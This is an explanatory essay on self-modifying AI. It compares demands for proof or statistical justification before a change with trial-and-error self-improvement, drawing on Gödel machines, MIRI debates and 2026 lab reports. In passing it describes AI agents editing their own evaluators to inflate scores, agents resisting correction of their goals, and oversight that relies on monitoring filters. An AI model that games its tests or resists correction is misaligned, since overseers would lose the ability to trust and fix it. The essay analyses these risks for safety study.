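# Should AI systems justify changes to their own architecture before making them, or learn by trial and error?

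## What does it mean for an AI to change its own architecture, and what would justify a change?

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, design, weights or training procedure and that lasts beyond the current task. Some systems already do this in a modest way. For example, a program that writes software for people can also rewrite the software it runs on. Researchers disagree about when such a system should keep a change. Some, in a tradition rooted in mathematical logic, think the system should first show why the change helps, ideally by proof. Others would let the system try changes that nobody can explain and keep the ones that test well, which is closer to evolution and everyday engineering.

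Here, "architecture" means the lasting design of the whole system, including the network's structure, the procedure that trains it and the program around it. In machine learning, the word often means only the layout of a neural network.

### What a system can change

Most of these systems are agents built on a language model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ is the scaffold, the program around the model. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, consists of instructions, memory, tools and control logic. An agent also builds up temporary state as it works, such as a half-finished plan, but Ren and colleagues leave this out of the definition because it normally disappears when the task ends. So an agent modifies itself if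 it writes "run the tests before finishing" into its permanent instructions, but not if it only notices a mistake and tries again.

The scaffold is the easiest part to change because it is ordinary text and code, and restoring the old file undoes an edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold and keeps versions that do well in tests. Agents also change their weights, though usually indirectly. The agent produces attempts or critiques, and a separate training program uses them to update the weights. This is slower and takes far more computing power than editing the scaffold, and it affects everything the model does.

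Changes to network structure mostly appear in a successor, the system that exists after the change. In neural architecture search, a controller program proposes network designs and learns from how well they perform, but it does not redesign itself. A language model normally cannot replace its own layers and keep working, because a new structure needs new training. The training procedure is easier to change because it is code, and language models now write and speed up a good deal of the code that trains other models.

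An agent can also change the procedure that proposes changes. A coding agent edits itself with the same tools it uses for its users' work, so improving a tool may also improve the changes the agent proposes later. This is the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that adopts a change only after proving that it helps, is the extreme case because it can revise every component, including its theorem prover.

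The remaining component is the evaluator, the tests and scores the system uses to judge a change. Some systems change this too. In Meta's 2024 work on self-rewarding language models, a model grades its own answers and trains on the grades, so each update also changes the grader. The alternative is a protected evaluator, whose tests, test data and decision rule the system cannot alter. Protection matters because a system that can edit its tests can raise its scores without improving.

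### Proposing, testing and adopting

Trial-and-error systems run some version of the same loop. The loop starts with the incumbent, the version now in use. Some process, often the incumbent itself, proposes an edit and applies it to a copy to produce a candidate. The evaluator runs the candidate on a set of tasks. An adoption rule then determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, joins an archive of versions that later changes can start from, or is discarded.

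Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small, clean example. Whenever the company releases a model, its staff give that model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The loop works so well here partly because people fixed the goal and the measure beforehand, so a faster program that passes the checks is easy to recognise, whatever the reason for its speed.

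The loop contains two decisions, whether to try a change and whether to adopt it, and each can have its own standard of justification. If a trial runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to anything that matters, a bad candidate wastes some computing time and little else, so a hunch may be reason enough to run it. Much more is at stake in adoption, because the change will affect every later task and perhaps every later proposal. Someone who insists on justification "before making a change" could mean either decision, and the demand is far more burdensome if it applies to trials.

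The sandbox still has to contain the system being tested, and some changes are hard to test without a lot of compute. A new way of training a large model may need a large training run to show its effects, and small experiments can mislead. For example, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

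A designer who can count on undoing a change can reasonably ask for less evidence before making it, at least where any damage would be noticed in time to reverse the change. The success-story algorithm, which Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues developed in the 1990s, undoes earlier self-modifications if they have not led to faster long-term gains in reward.

### Six standards and one small change

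People who argue for a change may be claiming that it helps for a particular reason, simply that it helps, or only that it does no harm. Evidence for one of these claims can be almost worthless for another.

A coding agent might have an editing tool that can only overwrite whole files. To fix one line in a 900-line file, the model would have to write out all 900 lines again. The agent might then propose a tool that takes a start line, an end line and replacement text, and changes only that range. What should the agent have to show before it adopts the tool? The figures that follow are invented.

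With **no justification**, the agent accepts any change it proposes. This is defensible for sandboxed trials, but as a rule for adopting changes, it lets good and bad edits accumulate with no means of separating them.

The agent must write a **rationale** explaining why the change should help. In this case, it writes that shorter output costs less and gives the model fewer chances to garble lines that needed no edit. This is plausible, and a reviewer can dispute it, but it is only a claim about why the tool helps. A language model can write an equally fluent rationale for a bad change.

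**A benchmark gain.** The agent runs both versions on 20 programming tasks. The incumbent solves 9 and the candidate solves 11. This is the first evidence that the tool helps, but it is weak. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the incumbent could easily score 9 on one run and 11 on the next.

**A statistical certificate** requires the agent's designers to choose a measure and a tolerable chance of error in advance, for example the share of tasks solved and a 5% limit. The candidate and the incumbent then attempt the same 200 new tasks. They have the same outcome on 164. Of the other 36, the candidate alone solves 24 and the incumbent alone solves 12. If the tool made no difference, each of those 36 would be a coin toss, and the chance of the candidate winning 24 or more would be about 3.3%. That is under the 5% limit, so the candidate passes.

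The certificate supports the claim that the candidate does better on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't explain why. If the new tool's description also advises the model to reread a file before editing it, that advice, rather than the line ranges, might have produced the whole gain.

One justification for a change is an explanation whose predictions have survived testing. To find out why the change helps, the agent has to turn its rationale into predictions that could fail. If the benefit comes from not rewriting lines that don't need to change, it should be large for long files and close to nothing for files of twenty lines. Accidental changes elsewhere in the file should become rarer. The gain should also vanish if a tester forces the new tool to replace the full file every time. The rival explanation predicts that the old tool plus the advice to reread would do just as well. If the line-range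 explanation survives, the agent can apply it elsewhere, for instance to its memory files, which might benefit from partial edits for the same reason.

**A formal proof.** This is a derivation from explicit axioms in which a program can check every step. Treat a file F as a list of n lines. For 1 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ n, define

replace(F, i, j, R) = (lines 1 to i − 1 of F), then R, then (lines j + 1 to n of F).

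Two theorems follow. Every line outside the range i to j keeps its exact content, and the new tool can make any edit to a non-empty file that the old one could, because setting i = 1 and j = n replaces the whole file. If the tool's code matches the definition, both theorems hold for every non-empty file, which no amount of testing could establish. Neither theorem implies that the agent will solve more tasks. Proving that would require axioms about how the language model behaves with the new tool and which tasks it will meet, and nobody has usable axioms of this kind for a current language model.

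The standards are listed from least to most demanding, but a change can meet a later one without meeting the earlier ones. A proof establishes only its theorem. The certificate from 200 tasks is better evidence of whether the tool is worth having than either theorem above.

The claim that a change does no harm is harder to justify than the others. Suppose the model sometimes miscounts and replaces lines 41 to 48 when it meant 42 to 48, and line 41 checked whether a user had permission to delete records. If no test covers that check, the candidate keeps its benchmark gain and its certificate. The explanation is still correct, because the candidate does handle long files better. The theorem about untouched lines also still holds, because line 41 was inside the range that the model gave. Catching the error takes a separate search for harm, which can cover only harms that somebody thought to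 look for, so "it does no harm" can mean only that it does none of the harms on a list. Proof can help with a specific harm, for example by showing that the tool never writes outside the project's folder.

### From Good's speculation to the laboratories of 2026

The idea is much older than any system that could carry it out. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*). Good did not propose a mechanism. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own rules of thumb, but, as Schmidhuber pointed out in 1987,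 it relied heavily on a human user to weed out the bad ones. Schmidhuber's own scheme was a system that generates and evaluates altered descendants of itself, and so improves its way of learning as well as its solutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky later coined the term "seed AI" for a system that can modify its own architecture as well as learn new content.

By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors, under human direction. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Alphabet has said that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Code share is a weak measure of who directs the work, so Anthropic published a different measure in September. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Claude led about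 26% of the company's model research and development in August, where "led" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gave the February figure as under 1% and noted that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Claude models also did the rating, which is some reason not to rely on the exact number.

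METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

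People still approve the large decisions. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wrote that people still choose what to work on, decide which ideas and findings deserve more effort, and make the final decision on whether a system is scaled up, paused or released. Approval of individual changes is passing partly to machines. At Anthropic, engineers direct and review Claude's code, but an automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it merges. Anthropic found in a retrospective test that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Its oversight of what agents do already depends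 on heavy filtering. 凤凰网 reported that monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

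## Why require a justification before each change?

People who want a justification before every change usually have in mind a system that rewrites itself many times and becomes far more capable, until nobody can correct it. That would be more serious than a coding agent adopting a bad editing tool, which wastes some of its users' time until somebody restores the old file. Much of the argument for requiring justifications comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of AI safety.

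The case for requiring a justification before each change has four premises, and there are serious replies to all of them. The first two are that small risks accumulate over a long series of changes and that some damage is permanent. The third is that tests cannot cover the situations that a much more capable successor will meet, and the fourth is that a change can alter a system's goals while its test scores stay the same.

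### Small risks over many changes

Suppose that each change has a 1% chance of doing lasting damage, regardless of how earlier changes went. The chance that 1,000 changes do no lasting damage is then 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. To raise that chance to 95%, the risk per change has to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

In Muehlhauser's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein, a mathematician who took part in MIRI's workshops, considered an AI that rewrites itself billions of times. To keep the same goals throughout, it must have only a tiny chance of going wrong at each rewrite. Fallenstein said a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success, though not strictly necessary. (A billion risks of that size add up to 1%.) The only way Fallenstein knew to become that sure of anything was a machine-checked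 formal proof.

The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, that the risk stays constant and that nobody repairs the damage.

The risks of successive changes are probably not independent. If one method approves every change, the changes will tend to be safe together or unsafe together. If there is a 10% chance that the method has a flaw that lets damage through one time in ten, and otherwise it has no flaw, the first change carries a 1% risk. The chance of surviving 1,000 changes is about 90%, whereas it would be close to zero if each change carried an independent 1% risk. Nearly all the risk comes from having chosen a bad method. In that case a designer should spend most of the effort on justifying the method, and much less on each change.

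Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested approaching this kind of problem with a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Muehlhauser put the suggestion to Fallenstein. A gambler's money is a martingale if he makes only fair bets. If he starts with £1 and cannot go into debt, he has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, however long he bets. The same limit would cover any number of self-modifications if designers had a measure of danger that started at 1, meant disaster at 100, never fell below zero and never rose in expectation. Fallenstein agreed that this is more flexible than a fixed risk per step, but answered that most rewrites would still need extremely high confidence. That may overstate the difficulty, since the limit holds even if every step involves some chance. But somebody would have to show that each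 change does not raise the expected danger, and nobody has a usable measure of danger to an AI's goals.

The risk doesn't have to stay constant either. It could fall as the system gets better at checking its successors, or if designers allow less error with each change. It could also rise, because more capable successors are harder to understand.

The risk of accumulated damage depends mostly on whether later changes can repair it. If each change has a 1% chance of damaging a sound system and a 50% chance of repairing a damaged one, then in the long run the system is damaged about 2% of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.51), whether it makes a thousand changes or a billion. Without repair, damage becomes almost certain as changes accumulate. The accumulation argument therefore applies fully only to damage that later changes will not undo.

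### Damage that makes the next decision

Some faults last because the damaged system decides whether to accept the next change. For example, an agent might reject any candidate that writes files outside its project folder. An edit meant to speed up the agent's checks then accidentally removes that rule, so the agent accepts the next candidate that writes elsewhere. If someone later proposes restoring the rule, the agent finds in testing that its checks run slower with no gain, and it rejects the repair.

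In the interview, Fallenstein expected a future AI to accept some image-processing methods simply because they had worked well, since it could recover from a mistake there. She did not expect it to rely on past performance alone for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep its goals.

Unjustified changes become more worrying as a system becomes more capable. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) pointed out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that people correct present-day AI systems by shutting them down and editing their code. A system smarter than its programmers might acquire new hardware or build other agents, and it would have a reason to resist correction, because changing its goals would make its present ones less likely to be achieved. They argued that if a system becomes that intelligent by modifying itself, its effect on the world depends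 entirely on whether the original agent reasoned correctly about its modifications.

One reply is to take the decision away from the system, using backups of old versions and a protected evaluator. Fallenstein accepted part of this in a comment under her *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014). She thought a small protected layer that only people can modify would probably be enough for AI that helps programmers with low-level tasks on the way to human-level AI. She doubted that it would work for an AI acting freely in the world, because the design assumes a fixed boundary between the system and its surroundings. Such an AI could leave the protected layer alone and build a second system without one. A coding agent in a sandbox fits the first case, as long as it cannot act outside the sandbox.

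### Situations that no test can sample

Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search went beyond its designers' expectations. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs and keeps the ones that score well, to make an electronic oscillator. The algorithm found a design that used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this design in a simulation that contained only the parts the designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that extensive testing and a feeling that the system will go on working are not enough for a system of human-level intelligence or above. They also wanted a formal understanding of why it should behave well.

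Test conditions differ most from actual use when a change comes early in a long series. In the interview, Fallenstein asked whether such a change would still have the intended results after the AI had become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having the later system's resources.

A broad enough test might close some of the gap. In her 2014 post, Fallenstein described the initial position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and said she hoped she was not misrepresenting him. If an agent proved fifty interesting theorems, and top mathematicians judged the proofs correct and insightful, he expected it to keep its goals through an intelligence explosion, though he did not assume those goals would be good. Fallenstein answered that theorem-proving leaves some kinds of reasoning untested. An agent might discover that the world does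 not contain the things its goals refer to, as when a goal refers to atoms and the agent later adopts a physics based on quantum fields. Or it might stop thinking of itself as separate from the world it acts on. As far as she could tell, Yudkowsky's view shifted significantly.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that both problems are part of making good predictions about the world. A system could predict well in some settings and badly in these, but he thought this unlikely and avoidable with ordinary techniques. People do cope with environments very unlike the ones they evolved in. Fallenstein answered that natural selection is much better than human engineers at producing robust systems, so people's adaptability may not be a general feature of intelligence.

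The argument from untested situations is strong for changes that greatly increase what a system can do, but weak for small changes. For example, an agent with a better editing tool will mostly meet the same kinds of files as before. Proof doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people's evidence for axioms about the world still comes from situations they have already seen.

### Changed goals, unchanged scores

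Two candidates can pass the same tests for different reasons. One might aim to write working programs, and the other to write programs that pass whatever tests its users run. As long as the tests are good, both candidates get the same score. A later section covers observed cases of damage that tests missed.

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a post preserved on Arbital, Christiano agreed that the biggest concern is an error that makes the resulting AI hide that error. But he thought such errors would be rare, because a bug would have to change what the program was trying to achieve while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended, and most bugs simply break something. His argument seems right for mistakes in hand-written code. It is less reassuring for changes to a model's weights, because training on behaviour alone does little to separate goals that produce the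 same behaviour.

Stephen Omohundro argued in an influential 2008 paper that a sufficiently intelligent agent would protect its goals without any outside rule. Future versions of the agent are more likely to achieve its current goals if they share them, so the agent should refuse changes to its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this argument holds.

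At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and chooses the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any modification at any time. In one of their examples, a chess program that earns reward for winning finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum, 1.

Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it values the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest play earns 0.6 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady reward of r per step is then worth r ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10r.

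| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it assumes will act | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one the change installs | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

The ignorant agent is indifferent because it overlooks the effect of the rewrite on its later moves. It may therefore damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its successor will stop trying to win, and judges this by the goal it has now. Its value for an action a after a history h is

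Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V(h′, π′)].

Here E is the expected value, h′ is the history after the action and the world's response, u is the present utility function, and γ is the discount factor (0.9 above). V is the value of letting the newly installed policy π′ make the later choices, still according to u.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if the agent's first policy is optimal by this formula, every policy it later installs will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. At each step, a policy that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent won't install it. The agent can still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster. The guarantee covers the situations the agent reaches, and it assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on which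 modifications the agent has made.

The result depends on the agent having a good deal of foresight. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) restates the conditions more plainly. The agent must use a model to evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function, and it must be able to predict how a modification will affect its later policy. Its reward function must also not favour the modification. Some common learning methods don't meet these conditions. Model-free agents learn the value of actions from experience without modelling the future. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the agent will follow the best policy afterwards, even if it will follow a different one.

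The theorem also assumes a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent that may choose any action whose value is within ε of the best. After t steps of possible self-modification, its worst-case loss is

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss starts at 0.01 out of a possible 10 and reaches 10 by step 67. Because the agent discounts future losses, a total loss 66 steps away counts today as 10 × 0.9^66, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent can accept a successor that will cause it.

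Mistaken knowledge doesn't compound in this way. If a perfect optimiser has a utility function that is off by at most 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however often it modifies itself. These are worst cases in a model with unlimited self-modification and no human correction. Tětek and colleagues did not claim that every such agent would do this badly. Still, the results show that the accumulation argument does not depend on random accidents, because slightly careless choices can also compound.

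Preserving an agent's goals is good only if those goals are good. As Everitt and colleagues noted, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. An agent meant to learn its values gradually may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board to get the reward without winning.

An agent that cared about its goals but couldn't predict how its successor would behave might decline to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argued that an AI has much the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. Salib allowed for exceptions, including an AI that can improve itself but lacks the abilities to recognise the danger. Such a system would not hold back by itself, so people have good reason to require it to justify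 each change first.

### Can ordinary reasoning manage it?

The demand for near-certainty can seem odd, because people make decisions about their own future all the time without proofs. Steinhardt raised this point in a comment on Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. MIRI was studying the logical obstacles that arise when a system reasons about itself. Steinhardt observed that people predict their own behaviour well enough despite those obstacles, and asked why AI should be different. He added that computer scientists routinely prove useful facts about programs, although no method can do so for every program.

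Fallenstein answered with a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. If it relied on careful but imperfect human reasoning, she argued, it would either end up broken or with very different values, or realise that it could not be confident enough and stop well short of a billion changes. Formal proof was the only way she knew to be confident enough about most of the changes. She wrote that a convincing case that an emulation could safely get through many changes by ordinary reasoning would have moved her towards Steinhardt's view.

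Steinhardt proposed that the AI should choose only successors that are easy to analyse, or should attach a proof of safety to each modification. Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started with the second idea. It becomes difficult when the successor will also rely on proofs to approve its own successors, because Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can establish that what it proves is true. They did not reach agreement, but they clarified where they differed. Fallenstein asked whether Steinhardt thought there was probably some form of reasoning, closer to human reasoning than to logic, that is safe enough for self-modification. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, with some hedges. He also complained that the case for MIRI's approach was very abstract, and that the concrete examples he knew from his own work counted against it.

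Neither had direct evidence. No person has made a billion changes to their own brain, so human experience cannot show that ordinary reasoning would survive that many. But in posing the challenge, Fallenstein takes the billion changes for granted.

### Leaving the problem to a capable successor

Christiano rejected that number in his post on stable self-improvement. He argued that by the time AI does most AI design, a few large improvements will make the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by more than 13, so in the most extreme case people should talk about "tens" of changes rather than "billions". Developers can also batch small changes and check each batch as a whole. He estimated that waiting until a batch adds up to a 30% improvement slows progress by less than a quarter.

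Batching makes the required level of safety much easier to reach, though each change still calls for care. If each of 20 changes has an independent 1% risk of causing lasting damage, there is an 82% chance that none of them will. Raising that chance to 95% requires a risk of about 0.26% per change, roughly fifty times the risk allowed with 1,000 changes. Batching reduces the number of adoption decisions and lets people put more effort into each, but it doesn't remove the bugs inside a batch.

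Christiano's larger claim was that people can leave much of the problem to an AI that reasons as well as they do and shares their values. Such an AI could estimate the value of creating a particular successor as it would estimate anything else, weighing the risk of each change against the benefit. It should be no worse at this than the researchers who would otherwise do it. Earlier versions can also monitor later ones, and an unexpected problem is unlikely to get past several independent monitors at once. He acknowledged that demanding very high confidence could slow careful developers while less careful competitors raced ahead. But he expected a capable AI to also be as good as people at engineering reliable systems, and doubted that doing the work in advance would save much.

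Fallenstein was largely persuaded that an agent might safely make ten or twenty improvements of about 30% each if every version watched the next, checked its reasoning in detail and could shut it down. Twenty such improvements would make the agent about 190 times as efficient, and it might then be much better than people at working out how to continue safely. But she still didn't think the scheme was reliable enough for an entire intelligence explosion.

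She also attached two conditions. The first agent must share human values and reason as well as its human designers, and it must have a clean design that both it and they understand. She was unsure whether anyone could know that the agent would reason well about problems unlike any in its tests. She understood Yudkowsky to be more worried about knowing that it had the right goals. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argued that people could delegate much of the research to early smarter-than-human systems if they had good reason to trust the results, but could not safely delegate any problem to a highly intelligent agent with an incentive to deceive them.

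Current language models do not meet the condition about design. Fallenstein imagined finding a system's aims in a part of its memory labelled "goals", and nobody can do that with the weights of a large model. Christiano's plan could still work if tests and monitoring give people enough reason to trust a system whose aims they cannot inspect directly, but the first system in the series would then need a justification that it cannot provide itself.

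## How could an AI prove that a change will help before making it?

The Gödel machine is the most fully worked-out design for an AI that proves a change is worthwhile before making it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to construct formal statements that refer to themselves. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, but the design shows what a proof of improvement has to contain and where its premises come from.

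### The solver, the searcher and the axioms

The machine starts with two programs that share one computer. The solver does the ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a mediocre one. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. The computer runs in small steps called cycles and stops at cycle T. At each cycle, the state of its memory, s, is a long string of bits. Both programs are stored in that memory, so rewriting either one means changing some of the bits.

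The designer also supplies a utility function. Schmidhuber's usual example is

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here Env is the state of the machine's environment, t is the current cycle, r(t) is the reward at that cycle, and E is the expected value given s and Env. Utility is the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life. Looking for proofs uses up cycles in which the machine could have earned reward, so this measure reflects the reward lost to the search. A designer could choose a different formula, for example one based on the worst case.

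Proofs need premises. The designer writes them into the initial software as axioms, which fall into six groups.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 unless there is a jump |
| Reward | What earns reward, and what computations and actions cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
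| Environment | How the outside world may respond to the machine's outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty and strings | General rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation | The probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 |
| Initial state | The memory's contents at the start, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
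| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for u above |

The initial-state axioms describe the software that contains them. This self-reference is possible because a program can include instructions for printing its own complete text.

### The target theorem

The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. They have six special instructions. The instruction get-axiom copies an axiom into the proof, and apply-rule derives a new line from two earlier ones by a rule of logic. To save memory, delete-theorem removes a line. Another instruction, state2theorem, adds a line that records part of the machine's current memory. Nothing else can add a line, so a proof cannot contain an invalid step, and checking it takes almost no work. The instruction set-switchprog stores switchprog, the program that would carry out the proposed rewrite. Finally, check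 tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, the only kind of theorem that allows a rewrite. It has the form

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a bit of memory that starts at 0. At cycle t₁, the machine runs switchprog if the bit is 1; otherwise it keeps its present software and goes on searching. So the theorem means that switching at t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

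The time t₁ must be slightly in the future because checking takes time. If check finds a target theorem early enough, it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog. That program can replace the solver, the searcher or the axioms. It can even replace the utility function, but only if the proof shows that the replacement is better according to the current utility function. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' chess example kept its goal because it also judged changes by its current utility function.

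### Why the first provable change is good enough

Schmidhuber proved that, in a limited sense, a machine that adopts the first improvement it can prove does not settle for a small gain and miss a larger one. Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove a target theorem, which is that making the rewrite now has a higher value than continuing to search. The value of continuing to search includes every rewrite the searcher might find later.

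Suppose, with invented numbers, that candidate A would delete the searcher to give the solver more time. The machine would then earn 110 over its remaining life. If it waits instead, it has a 50% chance of finding candidate B, worth 140, and will otherwise adopt A a little later, for 109. Waiting is worth 124.5 on average, which is more than 110, so the target theorem for A is false and the machine cannot prove it from true axioms. If the chance of finding B is only 1%, waiting is worth about 109.3, and the machine does better by switching to A immediately.

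The general proof has the same structure. At t₁ the machine can either run the present switchprog or keep searching, which covers all the programs that the searcher could still produce. If the machine proves that running the switchprog has higher utility, then switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal".

The comparison also covers later changes. A rewrite that makes the machine's next decisions worse has a lower expected utility, and the target theorem includes this effect. In principle, this addresses the concern that damage could accumulate over many changes, because each proof covers the rest of the machine's life. In practice, the machine may have to rely on proofs that its successor has not yet found, which raises a separate logical problem.

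"Globally optimal" compares a rewrite only with what the present searcher would go on to find, so it doesn't rule out a much better program that the searcher would never reach. The theorem also assumes that the designer can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them. Consistent axioms may still be false, such as a set in which the robot's battery never runs down. The proof shows that the switch is the better choice in reality only if the axioms it uses are true.

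A rewrite can also raise expected utility while carrying a serious risk. If it has a 1% chance of destroying the machine and a 99% chance of doubling its reward, the machine can prove that it should go ahead. Fallenstein instead wanted near-certainty that the system's goals would survive. A designer could get closer to this by giving changed goals an enormous negative utility, but would then have to define "changed goals" formally.

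### Doubling the speed of a subroutine

Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is a rewrite that makes one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast. Suppose the machine has 10¹² cycles left, the subroutine would use a fifth of them, and the rewrite takes a million cycles to carry out. The rewrite then frees about 10¹¹ cycles, 100,000 times what it costs. A proof could go as follows:

1. By the hardware and initial-state axioms, the new subroutine gives the same output as the old one for every input, in half the cycles.
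2. The rewrite changes nothing else, so the machine can still find every proof it would have found, and sooner.
3. By the reward and utility axioms, the machine can use the spare cycles to earn more reward than it loses by spending a million cycles on the rewrite.
4. Switching therefore has higher expected utility than continuing without the rewrite.

The machine only has to establish which option is better, without calculating how much reward it will receive. The third step can still fail if all the reward depends on an event that extra computing time cannot influence. For such cases, a relaxed target theorem uses ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine adopt a change that provably does not make things worse.

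The proof is easy because the new subroutine computes exactly what the old one did. To replace its solver with one that behaves differently, the machine would have to prove something about how each would perform in the world. Schmidhuber expected limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and work out the details later.

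### Test results as premises

The machine can use evidence through the instruction state2theorem, which reads part of the memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls the instruction at cycle 7,770,000 and gets the theorem that bits 6 to 9 have the value 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. The instruction needs the time in between to read its clock and check that reading the bits won't change them. The memory includes inputs from outside, so anything the machine has measured can become a premise. Schmidhuber pointed out that the fastest way to find out what a program outputs is sometimes to run it.

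This makes the contrast between proof and trial and error less sharp. The coding agent described earlier tried a new editing tool on 200 tasks. The two versions had different outcomes on 36 of them, and the candidate won 24. Suppose that utility is the number of tasks solved. Suppose the environment axioms specify that future tasks come from the same source, and that whenever the two versions differ, the candidate wins with a fixed probability q, with all values of q equally likely before the test. The expected value of q after the test is then (24 + 1) ÷ (36 + 2), or about 0.66. Since this is above a half, the agent can prove that it should expect the candidate to solve more tasks than the current version.

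That would be a valid formal proof, but its evidence would come from the same test as the statistical certificate. The rest of the proof depends on the axiom about future tasks, which the agent has not proved. Under the same axioms, the candidate would look better even after winning a single test, because q would then have an expected value of two thirds. A Gödel machine would probably not switch that early, because its target theorem also includes the value of waiting, and a few more tests would use few resources.

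### Improvements that have no proof

Gödel showed that if a formal system is consistent, includes ordinary arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then some true statements can't be proved in it. These may include some target theorems, in which case a Gödel machine can't make the corresponding improvements, however much computing power it has.

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, looks like a more serious objection. It applies to properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Performing better than the current version is such a property.

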